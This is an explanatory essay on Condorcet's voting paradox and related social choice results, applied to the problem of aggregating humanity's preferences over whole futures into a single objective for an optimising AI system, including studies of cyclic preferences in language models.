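# Condorcet's Paradox: Cyclic Majorities over World States and the Aggregation of Human Values into One Objective

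## The voting paradox and the question it raises for a shared objective

Condorcet's paradox, or the voting paradox, is that majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member of the group ranks the options consistently. Most people can prefer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, described the paradox in 1785. It is a basic result of social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences or judgments into a collective one. Most work on the paradox concerns candidates and bills, but it arises in the same way when people compare whole futures.

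Take three futures. In A, humanity expands rapidly into space. In B, people live long lives on an Earth whose economy grows slowly. In C, a smaller population lives amid large wilderness. Suppose that humanity divides into three groups of equal size, with these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking makes sense by itself. Group 1 wants as much growth as possible. Group 2 wants a safe life on Earth and thinks the race into space is reckless. Group 3 cares most about wild nature, and if it cannot have C, it would rather industry leave the planet than spread slowly across it.

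Everyone now votes on the futures two at a time. Between A and B, groups 1 and 3 choose A, so A wins by two thirds to one third. Between B and C, groups 1 and 2 choose B, which wins by the same margin. Between C and A, groups 2 and 3 choose C, again by two thirds, so the votes don't put the futures in a consistent order. Whichever future humanity picks, two thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* introduces the paradox with the same three equal groups. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, illustrated it with three voters choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war.

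### Rankings, majorities and scores

An option is anything that people can rank against something else. The options A, B and C are world states, each a complete description of how things could be, ranked as a whole. Arrow used a similar concept, the "social state", which specifies how much of each good every person has, how much each person works, what resources go into each kind of production, and what the community does collectively, such as putting up statues to famous men. He let people rank social states by any standard they think relevant, so a believer in equality may rank them by how equal incomes are and ignore their own share. He also saw no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land and his distaste for the religion of people far away. Arrow considered deciding which of these preferences should count to be a value judgment itself. This matters for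 A, B and C because much of the disagreement among the three groups is about things other than their own lives.

A person's ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. All three rankings in the table have both properties. Together they form a profile, which is the list of all individuals' rankings.

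A profile determines the majority relation, which is the set of results of all the head-to-head votes. A beats B if more people prefer A to B than B to A. The majority margin is the number (or share) of people who prefer A to B minus the number (or share) who prefer B to A. In the example, two thirds of the people support the winner of each vote, so every margin is one third. The majority relation is complete as long as no vote is tied, but it is not transitive when it contains a majority cycle, a chain of options in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

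A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list has one, because the worst option can be given 1, the next 2, and so on. The majority relation in the example has none. A beats B and B beats C, so A's number must be higher than B's, and B's higher than C's. That puts A's number above C's. But C beats A, so C's number must also be higher than A's, which is impossible whatever numbers are chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes that one can give any single voter the best outcome on that voter's list, but pairwise majority voting yields no "social maximum" to aim for.

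### A cycle can sit beneath a winner

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. The three futures have no Condorcet winner, but a cycle can exist even when there is one. Suppose we add a compromise, D, with a few settlements in space, moderate growth on Earth and some protected wilderness, and every group ranks it second. The rankings become A-D-B-C, B-D-C-A and C-D-A-B. D beats A with the votes of groups 2 and 3, B with the votes of groups 1 and 3, and C with the votes of groups 1 and 2. D is therefore a Condorcet winner, although no group ranks it first, and A, B and C still form a cycle below it. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015), a teaching text, gives this construction and also the opposite case, in which every group ranks D third. D then loses to all the others, which leaves the cycle on top and no Condorcet winner.

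The top cycle, also called the Smith set, is the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside it. It applies in both cases. When D is in second place, the top cycle contains only D, though Miller remarks that the name fits badly here. When D is in third place, it contains A, B and C.

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every option then loses to some other option. If you start at any option and keep moving to one that beats the current one, you must eventually return to an option you have already visited, because there are finitely many. But a cycle can exist even when there is a Condorcet winner, as D shows. When ties are possible, definitions differ, because Miller requires a Condorcet winner to win every contest and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lets it draw some. In a large population with few indifferent people, exact ties are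 so unlikely that this difference seldom matters.

Which of the two facts matters depends on the task. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. They counted an election as paradoxical only if cyclic majorities left it without a Condorcet winner, and separately noted four cases of a cycle below a Condorcet winner. Their definition seems right for filling a single office, since a cycle among the losers doesn't change who wins. Someone who needs the whole ranking has to count both kinds of cycle. One practical reason Arrow wanted the whole ranking was that he expected the community to face such choices repeatedly, sometimes with one of the alternatives missing. If D proves physically impossible, humanity is left with the cycle among A, B and C.

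### From Llull to Arrow

Voting by pairs is much older than Condorcet. Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Mallorcan theologian and missionary, described it in three works. In his novel *Blanquerna*, nuns electing an abbess compare nine candidates two at a time, in 36 comparisons. A treatise from before 1283 has 16 candidates and 120 comparisons, and the winner of each comparison gets a point. In a short paper he wrote in Paris in 1299, candidates instead drop out one after another and the winner of the last round takes the office, according to *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings* (Drton, Hägele and colleagues, 2001).

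The evidence suggests that Llull did not discover the paradox, although encyclopedias sometimes credit him with it as well as the method. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer (2008), in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, observe that the full table of comparisons could have revealed a cycle, whereas the method of 1299 could not, because it leaves some comparisons unused. With the three futures, it might compare A with B and then the winner, A, with C. C wins, and nobody learns that B would have beaten it. McLean and colleagues take Llull's move from the full table to this weaker method as a sign that he never noticed cycling. This inference from his choice of method could be wrong, but nothing in the three procedures, as they and Drton and colleagues describe them, shows that he discovered the paradox. A faint medieval hint of it may come from Nicolaus Cusanus, the fifteenth-century churchman who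 knew Llull's 1299 paper and proposed scoring candidates by their places on each ballot instead. Cusanus used the word "syllogisms" oddly when recommending his scheme, and McLean and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of how a voter's ranking ties three candidates together, which separate pairwise comparisons can miss.

Barnett (2020), in *The French Connection*, translates the passage of Condorcet's 1785 *Essai* in which the first cycle appears. In it, 60 voters rank three candidates, A, B and C. The 23 voters who put A first all prefer B to C. Of the 19 who put B first, 17 prefer C to A and 2 prefer A to C. Of the 18 who put C first, 10 prefer A to B and 8 prefer B to A. So B beats C by 42 votes to 18, C beats A by 35 to 25, and A beats B by 33 to 27. Condorcet wrote that this system of results "implies contradiction". He had already found that two of the eight possible patterns of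 results for three candidates are contradictory. For five candidates he counted 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 amount to a ranking, but these counts don't show how often real voters produce each pattern.

Condorcet continued to support pairwise voting despite the contradiction. For a group that must elect someone, his general rule was to accept the majority results in order of size, from largest to smallest, until they determine an outcome. In his example, the two largest majorities are for B over C and C over A, so B wins and the smallest, for A over B, is discarded. (His fuller statement of the rule for many candidates is notoriously obscure.) The rule works here because the three majorities differ in size. With the three futures, every majority is exactly two thirds, so there is no smallest one to discard.

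Condorcet was calm about the paradox partly because he treated a vote as a judgment about which candidate was better, and the size of a majority as evidence about who was right. He took a contradictory result as a sign of "uncertainty" in the voters' opinions, and he held that how enlightened the voters were mattered far more than the form of their assemblies. According to *Truth and Probability*, an article on the history of the theory, he became a more ardent believer in democratic decisions after finding the paradox. That attitude is harder to maintain for world states. Better information may dissolve the cycle if groups 1, 2 and 3 disagree because some of them are wrong about what life in A would be like, but not if they fully understand all three futures and want different things.

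According to Barbaro and Kurella, the paradox fell into obscurity for nearly 150 years after Condorcet, though Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, independently worked out some of the same ideas in the nineteenth century. The Scottish economist Duncan Black later came upon the subject on his own. In the preface to *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1987), Black recalls that an early version of the work failed to find a publisher in 1947, that some chapters appeared as articles instead, and that he did not know at the time that the theory had a history. His articles began to appear in 1948. Two years later Arrow called the paradox of voting "well-known" and used it to introduce a much more general result, which he expanded into a book in 1951. *Duncan Black and group decision-making* (Igersheim, 2025) traces the quarrel over priority that followed. Arrow's book overshadowed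 Black's work, and Black was recognized only late as a founder of public choice, the economic study of politics.

### Why an optimising system needs a ranking

An optimising AI system chooses the available action whose expected results rank highest on some objective, so it needs a score for outcomes, or at least a ranking of them. Arrow described the economist's version of this task as assigning a social utility to every social state and then picking the best state that technology and resources allow. He added that the numbers are unnecessary if there is a complete and transitive ordering of the states. A parliament can work without such an ordering, because it votes only on the options before it and never has to rank the rest. The designer of an optimising system has to supply the ordering, or a procedure that generates it, before anyone knows which options will be available.

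Several proposals would take that score from what people collectively want. Developers already train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that score highly on a function fitted to people's comparisons. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to have a superintelligence act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Neither has to count majorities, so the cycle doesn't automatically arise in either. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the problem extends beyond any one voting method, because Arrow proved that every way of combining individual rankings into a group ranking must violate at least one of a short list of plausible conditions. A designer who wants to turn the three groups' rankings into a single score for A, B and C must therefore use something besides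 the majority votes, such as a rule for overriding one of the three majorities or a measure of how much each group cares. Whichever future then scores highest, there will be another that two thirds of humanity prefer to it.

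## How consistent individuals produce a cyclic majority

In the cycle of A, B and C, a different coalition of two groups produces each of the three wins. No group belongs to all three coalitions, because its members would then have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is inconsistent. "The majority" in a cycle therefore refers to several overlapping coalitions rather than one body with one set of opinions, and the preferences of these coalitions need not be consistent with one another.

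*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) codes a ranking of three options as yes-or-no answers to three questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? Of the eight possible sets of answers, six match the six possible rankings. The other two, all yes and all no, are the two directions of the cycle, and a consistent person never gives either. Group 1 answers yes, yes, no; group 2 no, yes, yes; and group 3 yes, no, yes. Majority voting takes the more common answer to each question separately, which gives yes, yes, yes, a set of answers that no group gave.

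Counting the questions separately discards the information that each person's three answers are consistent with one another. Suppose that in a different population, two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while the remaining third have the opposite cycle. The three votes come out the same as before, at two thirds each. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell this population, in which every person's preferences are cyclic, from the consistent one.

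### The exact condition for three options

With three options, the shares of people who hold each of the six rankings determine whether there is a cycle. The table shows which links each ranking supports and gives two profiles of 60 voters, the first of which is Condorcet's example from 1785.

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A | Condorcet's voters | After four change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
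| A-B-C | yes | yes | no | 23 | 23 |
| B-C-A | no | yes | yes | 17 | 17 |
| C-A-B | yes | no | yes | 10 | 6 |
| A-C-B | yes | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| B-A-C | no | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| C-B-A | no | no | yes | 8 | 12 |

Write s(ABC) for the share of people with the ranking A-B-C, and so on. Reading down the columns, the support for each link is:

- A over B: s(ABC) + s(CAB) + s(ACB)
- B over C: s(ABC) + s(BCA) + s(BAC)
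- C over A: s(BCA) + s(CAB) + s(CBA)

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) state in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the majority relation is cyclic if and only if all three sums are above one half or all three are below it. When all three are below one half, the cycle runs the other way, from A to C to B and back to A.

Condorcet's voters meet the condition, since the sums are 33, 42 and 35 out of 60, all above 30. If four of the ten people who rank C-A-B switch to C-B-A, the sums become 29, 42 and 35. The first is now below 30 while the others are above it, so there is no cycle, and the majority ranks B first, C second and A last.

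The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each support two links, and the other three rankings support one each, so the three sums add up to 1 plus the combined share of the first three rankings. If every sum exceeds one half, the total exceeds one and a half, so the first three rankings must together have more than half of the population. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since those rankings still have 46 of the 60 voters in the second profile.

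Each of the three rankings also needs some supporters. For example, only people with the ranking B-C-A prefer both B to C and C to A. Without them, the groups holding these two preferences would have no members in common, so they couldn't both be majorities.

### How strong a cycle can be

In the example, two thirds of the population supports each of the three links, which is the most support the weakest link in a cycle of three options can have. A cycle of k options has k links, and a consistent person can agree with at most k − 1 of them, because agreeing with all k would make their ranking cyclic. The shares of the population supporting each link therefore add up to at most k − 1, so the average share is at most (k − 1)/k. The weakest link's share can't exceed the average, so it is also at most (k − 1)/k, or two thirds for three options.

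In a majority cycle among three options, the narrowest majority can be at most two thirds. This limit is three quarters for four options and approaches 1 as more options are added. A population reaches the limit when it splits evenly among the rotations of a single ranking. For example, if a quarter of people hold each of the rankings W-X-Y-Z, X-Y-Z-W, Y-Z-W-X and Z-W-X-Y, then W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, each with 75% of the vote.

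Requiring a supermajority short of unanimity for a win prevents cycles only when there are few enough options. A threshold above two thirds eliminates cycles of three options (exactly two thirds is not enough, because the three futures reach it), but the four-option cycle still passes a threshold of 70%. At a threshold of 90%, cycles become possible with ten options, and at 99% with a hundred. Only unanimity rules out cycles for any number of options, and there are far more than a hundred ways the world could be. Even when a lower threshold prevents a cycle, it can leave the options unranked, as it does for the three futures at 70%, where none beats any other.

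The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved a more general version in 1979, which covers any rule that fixes which coalitions are large enough to win. A rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Every link of a cycle needs a winning coalition, and no consistent person can belong to all of them. So if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, a cycle is impossible and at least one option goes unbeaten. With at least that many options, some profile leaves every option beaten. The number for simple majority voting is 3, as the coalitions behind the three futures illustrate, except with four voters, where a majority is three people (75%) and the number is 4. It is also 4 for 100 voters and a threshold of 70.

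### Every cycle contains a triangle, if nothing is tied

Under simple majority voting without ties, any cycle of more than three options includes three that form a cycle themselves, which Liu and colleagues call a Condorcet triangle. Suppose that W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a triangle. If W beats Y, then W, Y and Z form one. In a longer cycle, the same step gives either a triangle or a cycle with one fewer option, so repeating it always leads to a triangle.

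The proof requires a majority preference between W and Y. The four-option example has none, because half of the people prefer W to Y and half prefer Y to W. X and Z are also tied, so the example has a cycle of four but no cycle of three. A supermajority threshold treats any majority that falls short of it as a tie, so it can remove every cycle of three and still leave longer cycles.

Exact ties hardly matter in a large population, so one can tell whether the majority relation over a thousand world states contains a cycle just by applying the six-share condition to every set of three states. Liu and colleagues use this shortcut to reduce questions about cycles of any length to questions about cycles of three.

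### Any pattern of wins can come from consistent voters

The bound limits how strong a cycle can be, but not which patterns of majority preference can occur. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, McGarvey (1953) proved that for any choice of a winner in each pair of options, there is a group of voters with consistent rankings whose simple majority preferences match it exactly.

The construction uses two voters for each pair of options. To make W beat X among four options, it adds one voter with the ranking W-X-Y-Z and one with Z-Y-W-X. Both prefer W to X. They disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. For example, the first prefers W to Y, and the second prefers Y to W. Adding two such voters for each desired win produces the whole pattern, since each addition changes the margin for only one pair of options.

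For the cycle of three futures, this recipe uses one voter with each of the rankings A-B-C and C-A-B to make A beat B, B-C-A and A-B-C to make B beat C, and C-A-B and B-C-A to make C beat A. The six voters include two with each of the three rankings, which is the original example.

The recipe gives much narrower wins when there are more options. Ten options have 45 pairs and need 90 voters, and every vote ends 46 to 44. Adding more copies of a pair's couple widens the win for that pair. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) describes a construction of this kind, due to Debord, which produces any set of even margins.

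Strong majorities are possible for many complicated patterns too. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports earlier results by Shepardson and Tovey for patterns without ties. In any cyclic pattern on up to seven options, every win can have the support of at least two thirds of the voters at once. No higher share is possible for every win, because each such pattern contains a cycle of three options. With eight options, 96 patterns fall slightly short of two thirds, at 65%.

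McGarvey's recipe also uses more voters than necessary. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) recounts how Stearns cut the number of voters from n(n − 1) to n + 2 for n options, and how later work showed that the number needed grows only like n/log n. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, and Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show that five can produce every pattern on up to twelve. They also found patterns on 22 options that five voters cannot produce. These limits matter for a small committee, but a population of billions has more than enough voters to produce every pattern on any list of futures that people could compare one pair at a time.

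So each person's consistency alone is no reason to expect an orderly majority relation over world states. Any such reason has to come from what people want and how much they agree.

### One decision-maker with several criteria

A cycle can also appear with only one decision-maker. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), describe a benevolent dictator who wants to impose whatever programme the subjects would have chosen collectively. If majority rule is right for the group, it seems right for the dictator too, who then inherits any cycle in the group's majority preferences. Someone deciding only for themselves can also produce a cycle by treating several criteria as voters. The risk is greatest when they can rank the options on each criterion but have no common scale for trading the criteria off against each other. *Incomparability and Incommensurability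 in Choice* draws the parallel with Arrow's problem, in which the welfare of different people has no common scale.

Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used an experiment on this point to argue that utility theory misdescribes many ordinary preferences. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit recount it, he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

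| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The candidates rank A-B-C by intelligence, B-C-A by looks and C-A-B by wealth, the same three rankings that the three groups of humanity have. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as expected if they chose whichever candidate in each pair was better on more criteria. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them in order of intelligence.

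The 17-to-0 split is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who ranks the candidates by intelligence and answers only the question about A and C carelessly produces exactly this cycle. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, raise this kind of objection against later experiments. But carelessness would have to be very common to explain all 17 cycles among 62 students, so some of the students may well have been counting criteria.

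Schmidt and Stolpe gave 98 economics students choices between health states that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life left and the days of migraine per week. Choosing whichever state was better on most of these attributes would produce a cycle, and the researchers adjusted the values so that random slips would produce cycles in either direction about equally often. In two sets of choices, only 6 and 8 students answered in a cycle, and only 1 and 2 of them, respectively, did so in the direction that counting attributes predicts. People seem able to form cycles by counting attributes but usually don't, perhaps because most of them can weigh a large advantage against a small one.

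A stricter version of the rule, which may be more tempting, can also produce a cycle if there are enough options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone comparing two options on twelve equally important dimensions. If one option is better on eleven of them, it is hard to resist calling it the better option. Yet the bound of (k − 1)/k implies that this rule can produce a cycle with twelve options.

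Majority cycles can also arise when people rank AI models by treating several metrics as voters. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined results on MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, an older GPT-4 model beats a Qwen1.5 model on accuracy and brevity, the Qwen model beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. By searching through many combinations of metrics and models, they found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But when they fixed the metrics as accuracy, speed and brevity and tried 83 sets of models on every subject, the majority ranking was transitive in 3,825 of 4,731 cases.

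### Cycles in a language model's choices

Language models asked to choose between two items at a time also produce cycles, which researchers usually treat as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that the choices come from a mixture of consistent orderings, so the cycles arise much as they do in a vote. They had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare items in four sets of 50: American cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they are, and people a runaway car might hit.

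They first tested the noise explanation. If each item has one fixed score and independent noise affects each choice, a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this pattern far more than noise would produce, even when the wording and the order of presentation stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

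Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. By McGarvey's theorem, enough consistent orderings can reproduce any pattern of wins, so a good fit to the observed cycles would be weak evidence. Better evidence comes from a test in which they hid all the comparisons of a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden comparisons as well as or better than a single set of scores did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

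Several orderings need not mean several sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent check on the orderings they inferred.

They applied the same method to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found three orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favours saving children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favours saving doctors, executives and other people of high status. The third, with the remaining 15%, fits neither pattern. These are noisy tendencies rather than exact rankings. If 59% of people shared one exact ranking, they would win every head-to-head vote however the others voted, so there could be no cycle.

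## Which preferences over world states rule out cycles and which invite them

A majority cycle cannot arise if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, meaning that each person has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose that the only open question about the future is how much of the Earth's land to leave wild, from 10% to 90%. People with single-peaked preferences can still disagree a lot, since their favourites can lie anywhere in that range, and two people who both want 30% may disagree about whether 20% is better than 50%.

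### Why a single line prevents cycles

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Suppose the voters are ordered from left to right by their favourites, and m is the favourite of the voter in the middle. The median voter prefers m to any option x to the left of m. So does every voter further right in the order, because m is either that voter's favourite or lies between it and x. Together they are more than half of the voters, so m beats x. The same argument with left and right exchanged shows that m beats every option to its right.

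Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles among the remaining options. Preferences among any three options are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two and they don't form a cycle. When nothing is tied, any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so longer cycles can't occur either.

With three options, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle option last. The futures A, B and C fail this test whichever one we put in the middle, because group 1 ranks C last, group 2 ranks A last and group 3 ranks B last. If group 3 changed its ranking from C-A-B to C-B-A, everyone's preferences would be single-peaked on the line A, B, C, and B would win.

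In 1966, the economist Amartya Sen found a weaker condition, which he called value restriction. Among any three options, at least one must have a place (best, middle or worst) where nobody ranks it. Single-peaked preferences satisfy this condition, and so do several other patterns that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. For example, some people may want to do something thoroughly and others not at all, while nobody's first choice is to do it halfway. Value restriction prevents cycles because a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs supporters of each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Together, these rankings put every option in every place. If one option is missing from one place, one of the rankings has no supporters and the cycle is impossible. The same reasoning rules out the reverse cycle.

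Among billions of people, somebody will hold almost any ranking, so neither condition will hold exactly, but one can still measure the share of people who fit the best single line. For the three futures the share is two thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no indifference. A high share makes a cycle less likely but doesn't rule one out. Of Condorcet's 60 voters from 1785, 50 fit the line A, B, C, but their majorities were still cyclic. A cycle is possible even when 98% fit. If 49% of people hold the ranking A-B-C, 49% hold B-C-A and 2% hold C-A-B, then A beats B with 51%, B beats C with 98% and C beats A with 51%. But this requires the 98% to split almost evenly.

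### Can discussion put people on one line?

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tests whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peaked. The idea is that people can come to agree on what a choice is about without agreeing on what to choose. In a discussion of energy, they may learn that gas is cleaner than coal but costs more, and that wind is cleaner still and costs even more. They then see the choice as a single trade-off between cost and the environment, and each person picks a favourite point on it.

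The data came from nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues. In such a poll, the organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issues in moderated small groups and questioning competing experts, then answer the interview questions again. Between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options on each issue. The table gives the average share of participants whose rankings fit the best single line.

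| Issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with little earlier public attention (electricity policies in Texas, sharing of tax revenue around New Haven) | 49% | 63% |
| Three with moderate attention (goals for electricity supply in Texas) | 31% | 42% |
| Three with a lot of attention (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 75% | 74% |

The average rise across the thirteen issues was 10 percentage points. The largest, from 52% to 80%, was on tax sharing, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Agreement about first choices increased on only four issues and fell slightly on average, so people didn't simply converge on the same favourite. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by 5 among the others. This fits the idea that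 learning about the options matters, though people who know more may also differ in other ways.

Some evidence suggests that the discussions themselves caused the change. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. On tax sharing, each half's increase came largely or entirely while that half was discussing it.

However, in List and colleagues' tables, every issue has a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion. So they observed preferences moving towards a structure that makes cycles less likely, but they never observed discussion removing a cycle at the top. Their measure also uses whichever line fits best at the time, and that line changed on eight of the thirteen issues.

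The Texas goals are the study's closest equivalent to a comparison of world states, because participants had to rank cost, environmental quality, reliability and other aims against each other. In the two polls with five goals, only 36% and 33% of participants fitted a single line even after the weekend. Ingham (2013) sees neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence for the effect that advocates of deliberation expect. That judgement seems too harsh for New Haven's tax question. But discussion can also draw attention to a consideration that most people had overlooked, which may happen more often when the subject is the whole future.

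### Cycles in two or more dimensions

World states differ in many respects, and two are enough to make majority cycles possible. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) sets out the standard theory, which treats options as points in a space. For example, the options could be points on a map where places further east have more economic growth and places further north have more wild land. Each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. Along any straight line across the map, these preferences are single-peaked. But different people can form the majority on different lines, and these majorities need not agree on one point.

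Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of people whose ideal points all differ, a point is unbeaten by majority vote only if it is someone's ideal point and the other ideal points pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. Suppose one person's ideal point is at the centre of a map and four others have theirs one mile to the north, south, east and west. A proposal to move away from the centre attracts at most one person from each opposite pair, so at most two of the five support it and the centre wins.

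If the northern person's ideal shifts a tenth of a mile to the east, a short move from the centre to the east and very slightly south brings the outcome nearer to the northern, southern and eastern ideals. Three of the five people prefer this new outcome, so the centre is no longer a Condorcet winner. No other point is one either, because no other ideal point has the rest in opposite pairs around it. Real preferences will almost never have the exact symmetry that Plott's condition requires, although the condition is less strict if several people share the central ideal.

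Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if there is no unbeaten point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point on the map to any other. The proof uses median lines, which are lines with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If a point x is not on a median line, moving it across the line to just short of its mirror image gives a new point that beats x. Everyone whose ideal point is on the line or on the far side of it is closer to the new point than to x, and they are a majority.

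If the median lines don't all cross at one point, three of them form a triangle. For any point c inside the triangle, an outcome x always lies on the same side as c of at least one of the three lines, and reflecting x across that line moves it further from c. Repeating this step can move the outcome as far out as we like. From far enough away, a majority prefers any given target nearer the middle, so the last vote can move the outcome there, even if that target is far from what anyone wants.

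McKelvey's later theorem, in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), applies even when preferences aren't based on distances. It requires only that each person's preferences have a continuous utility function and that no two people's preferences coincide even in a small region. Virtually all options then belong to one majority cycle, including options that everyone ranks below some other option, so the top cycle doesn't help in choosing between them.

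Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, which people often confuse with McKelvey's, concerns paths along which the outcome moves continuously, with a majority in favour at every moment. Such a path can't jump across a median line as McKelvey's does, because it loses its majority when it reaches the line. Miller notes that in two dimensions this keeps the path essentially within the options for which there is no alternative that everyone prefers. A society that moves only in small steps on a two-dimensional map therefore has some protection against ending up somewhere everybody dislikes. World states have many more than two dimensions, so this protection may not extend to them.

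### Do votes really wander?

Both theorems are about which paths exist. They don't predict that a group will follow one. Someone has to propose each step, and a majority has to support it without thinking about what comes next. (How much power this gives to whoever controls the order of voting is a separate subject.)

The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and its radius, r, measures how far the ideal points are from Plott's symmetry. A single majority vote can move the outcome at most 2r farther from the yolk's centre, and any point loses to every point that is more than 2r closer to the centre. When the yolk is small, moving far outwards therefore takes many votes, while moving back takes few. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude in *Limits on Agenda Control* that plausible voting processes will probably end in the central area.

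The size of the yolk depends on how people's ideals are arranged. If billions of ideals are spread fairly evenly around a centre, the yolk could be small. But if humanity forms three tight clusters of equal size, the yolk is roughly the circle that fits inside the triangle between them, however many people each cluster contains. A large population therefore doesn't guarantee that majorities will pull towards a small central area on a question that splits people the way A, B and C do.

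The uncovered set is meant to specify more exactly where votes should end. One option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. Each of these can beat any rival in at most two steps, either directly or through an option in between. The set always exists, excludes everything unanimously worse, and lies within 4r of the centre of the yolk. Voters and parties who look ahead have a reason to stay inside it, because a covered proposal has a rival that does at least as well against every alternative.

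Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, compared this prediction with experiments. They first reexamined a 1978 study by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, who had run committees without a Condorcet winner and could not explain why the results clustered. Twelve of the fifteen committees had ended inside the uncovered set. Bianco and colleagues then ran 103 sessions of their own, paying each participant more the closer the final outcome was to that participant's assigned ideal point. Voting began at a point that was worse for every participant than some other points. Participants took turns in random order, each proposing a new point, until a majority voted to stop.

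| Group | Sessions | Ended inside the uncovered set | Inside or very close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 people, small uncovered set | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 people, first arrangement of ideals | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 people, second arrangement of ideals | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncovered set there took up 64% of the area that was not unanimously worse. In the next row it took up only 18%, so 17 hits out of 28 is far more than chance would give. The larger groups, which could talk little or not at all, ended inside the uncovered set less than half the time. Bianco and colleagues call the support resounding, which overstates these results. But the results are strong evidence against the idea that anything can happen, since 101 of the 103 sessions ended at a point that was not unanimously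 worse.

A central region narrows the choice for someone who needs a ranking of world states, but majorities can still be cyclic inside it.

### Dividing a fixed amount

The central region is least useful when people are dividing something among themselves. Suppose three people must divide 100 units and each cares only about their own share. They start at (50, 50, 0), where the first two people get 50 units each and the third gets nothing. The first and third people prefer (60, 0, 40), because both get more. The second and third then prefer (0, 40, 60) to that, and the first and second prefer (50, 50, 0) to (0, 40, 60), which completes the cycle.

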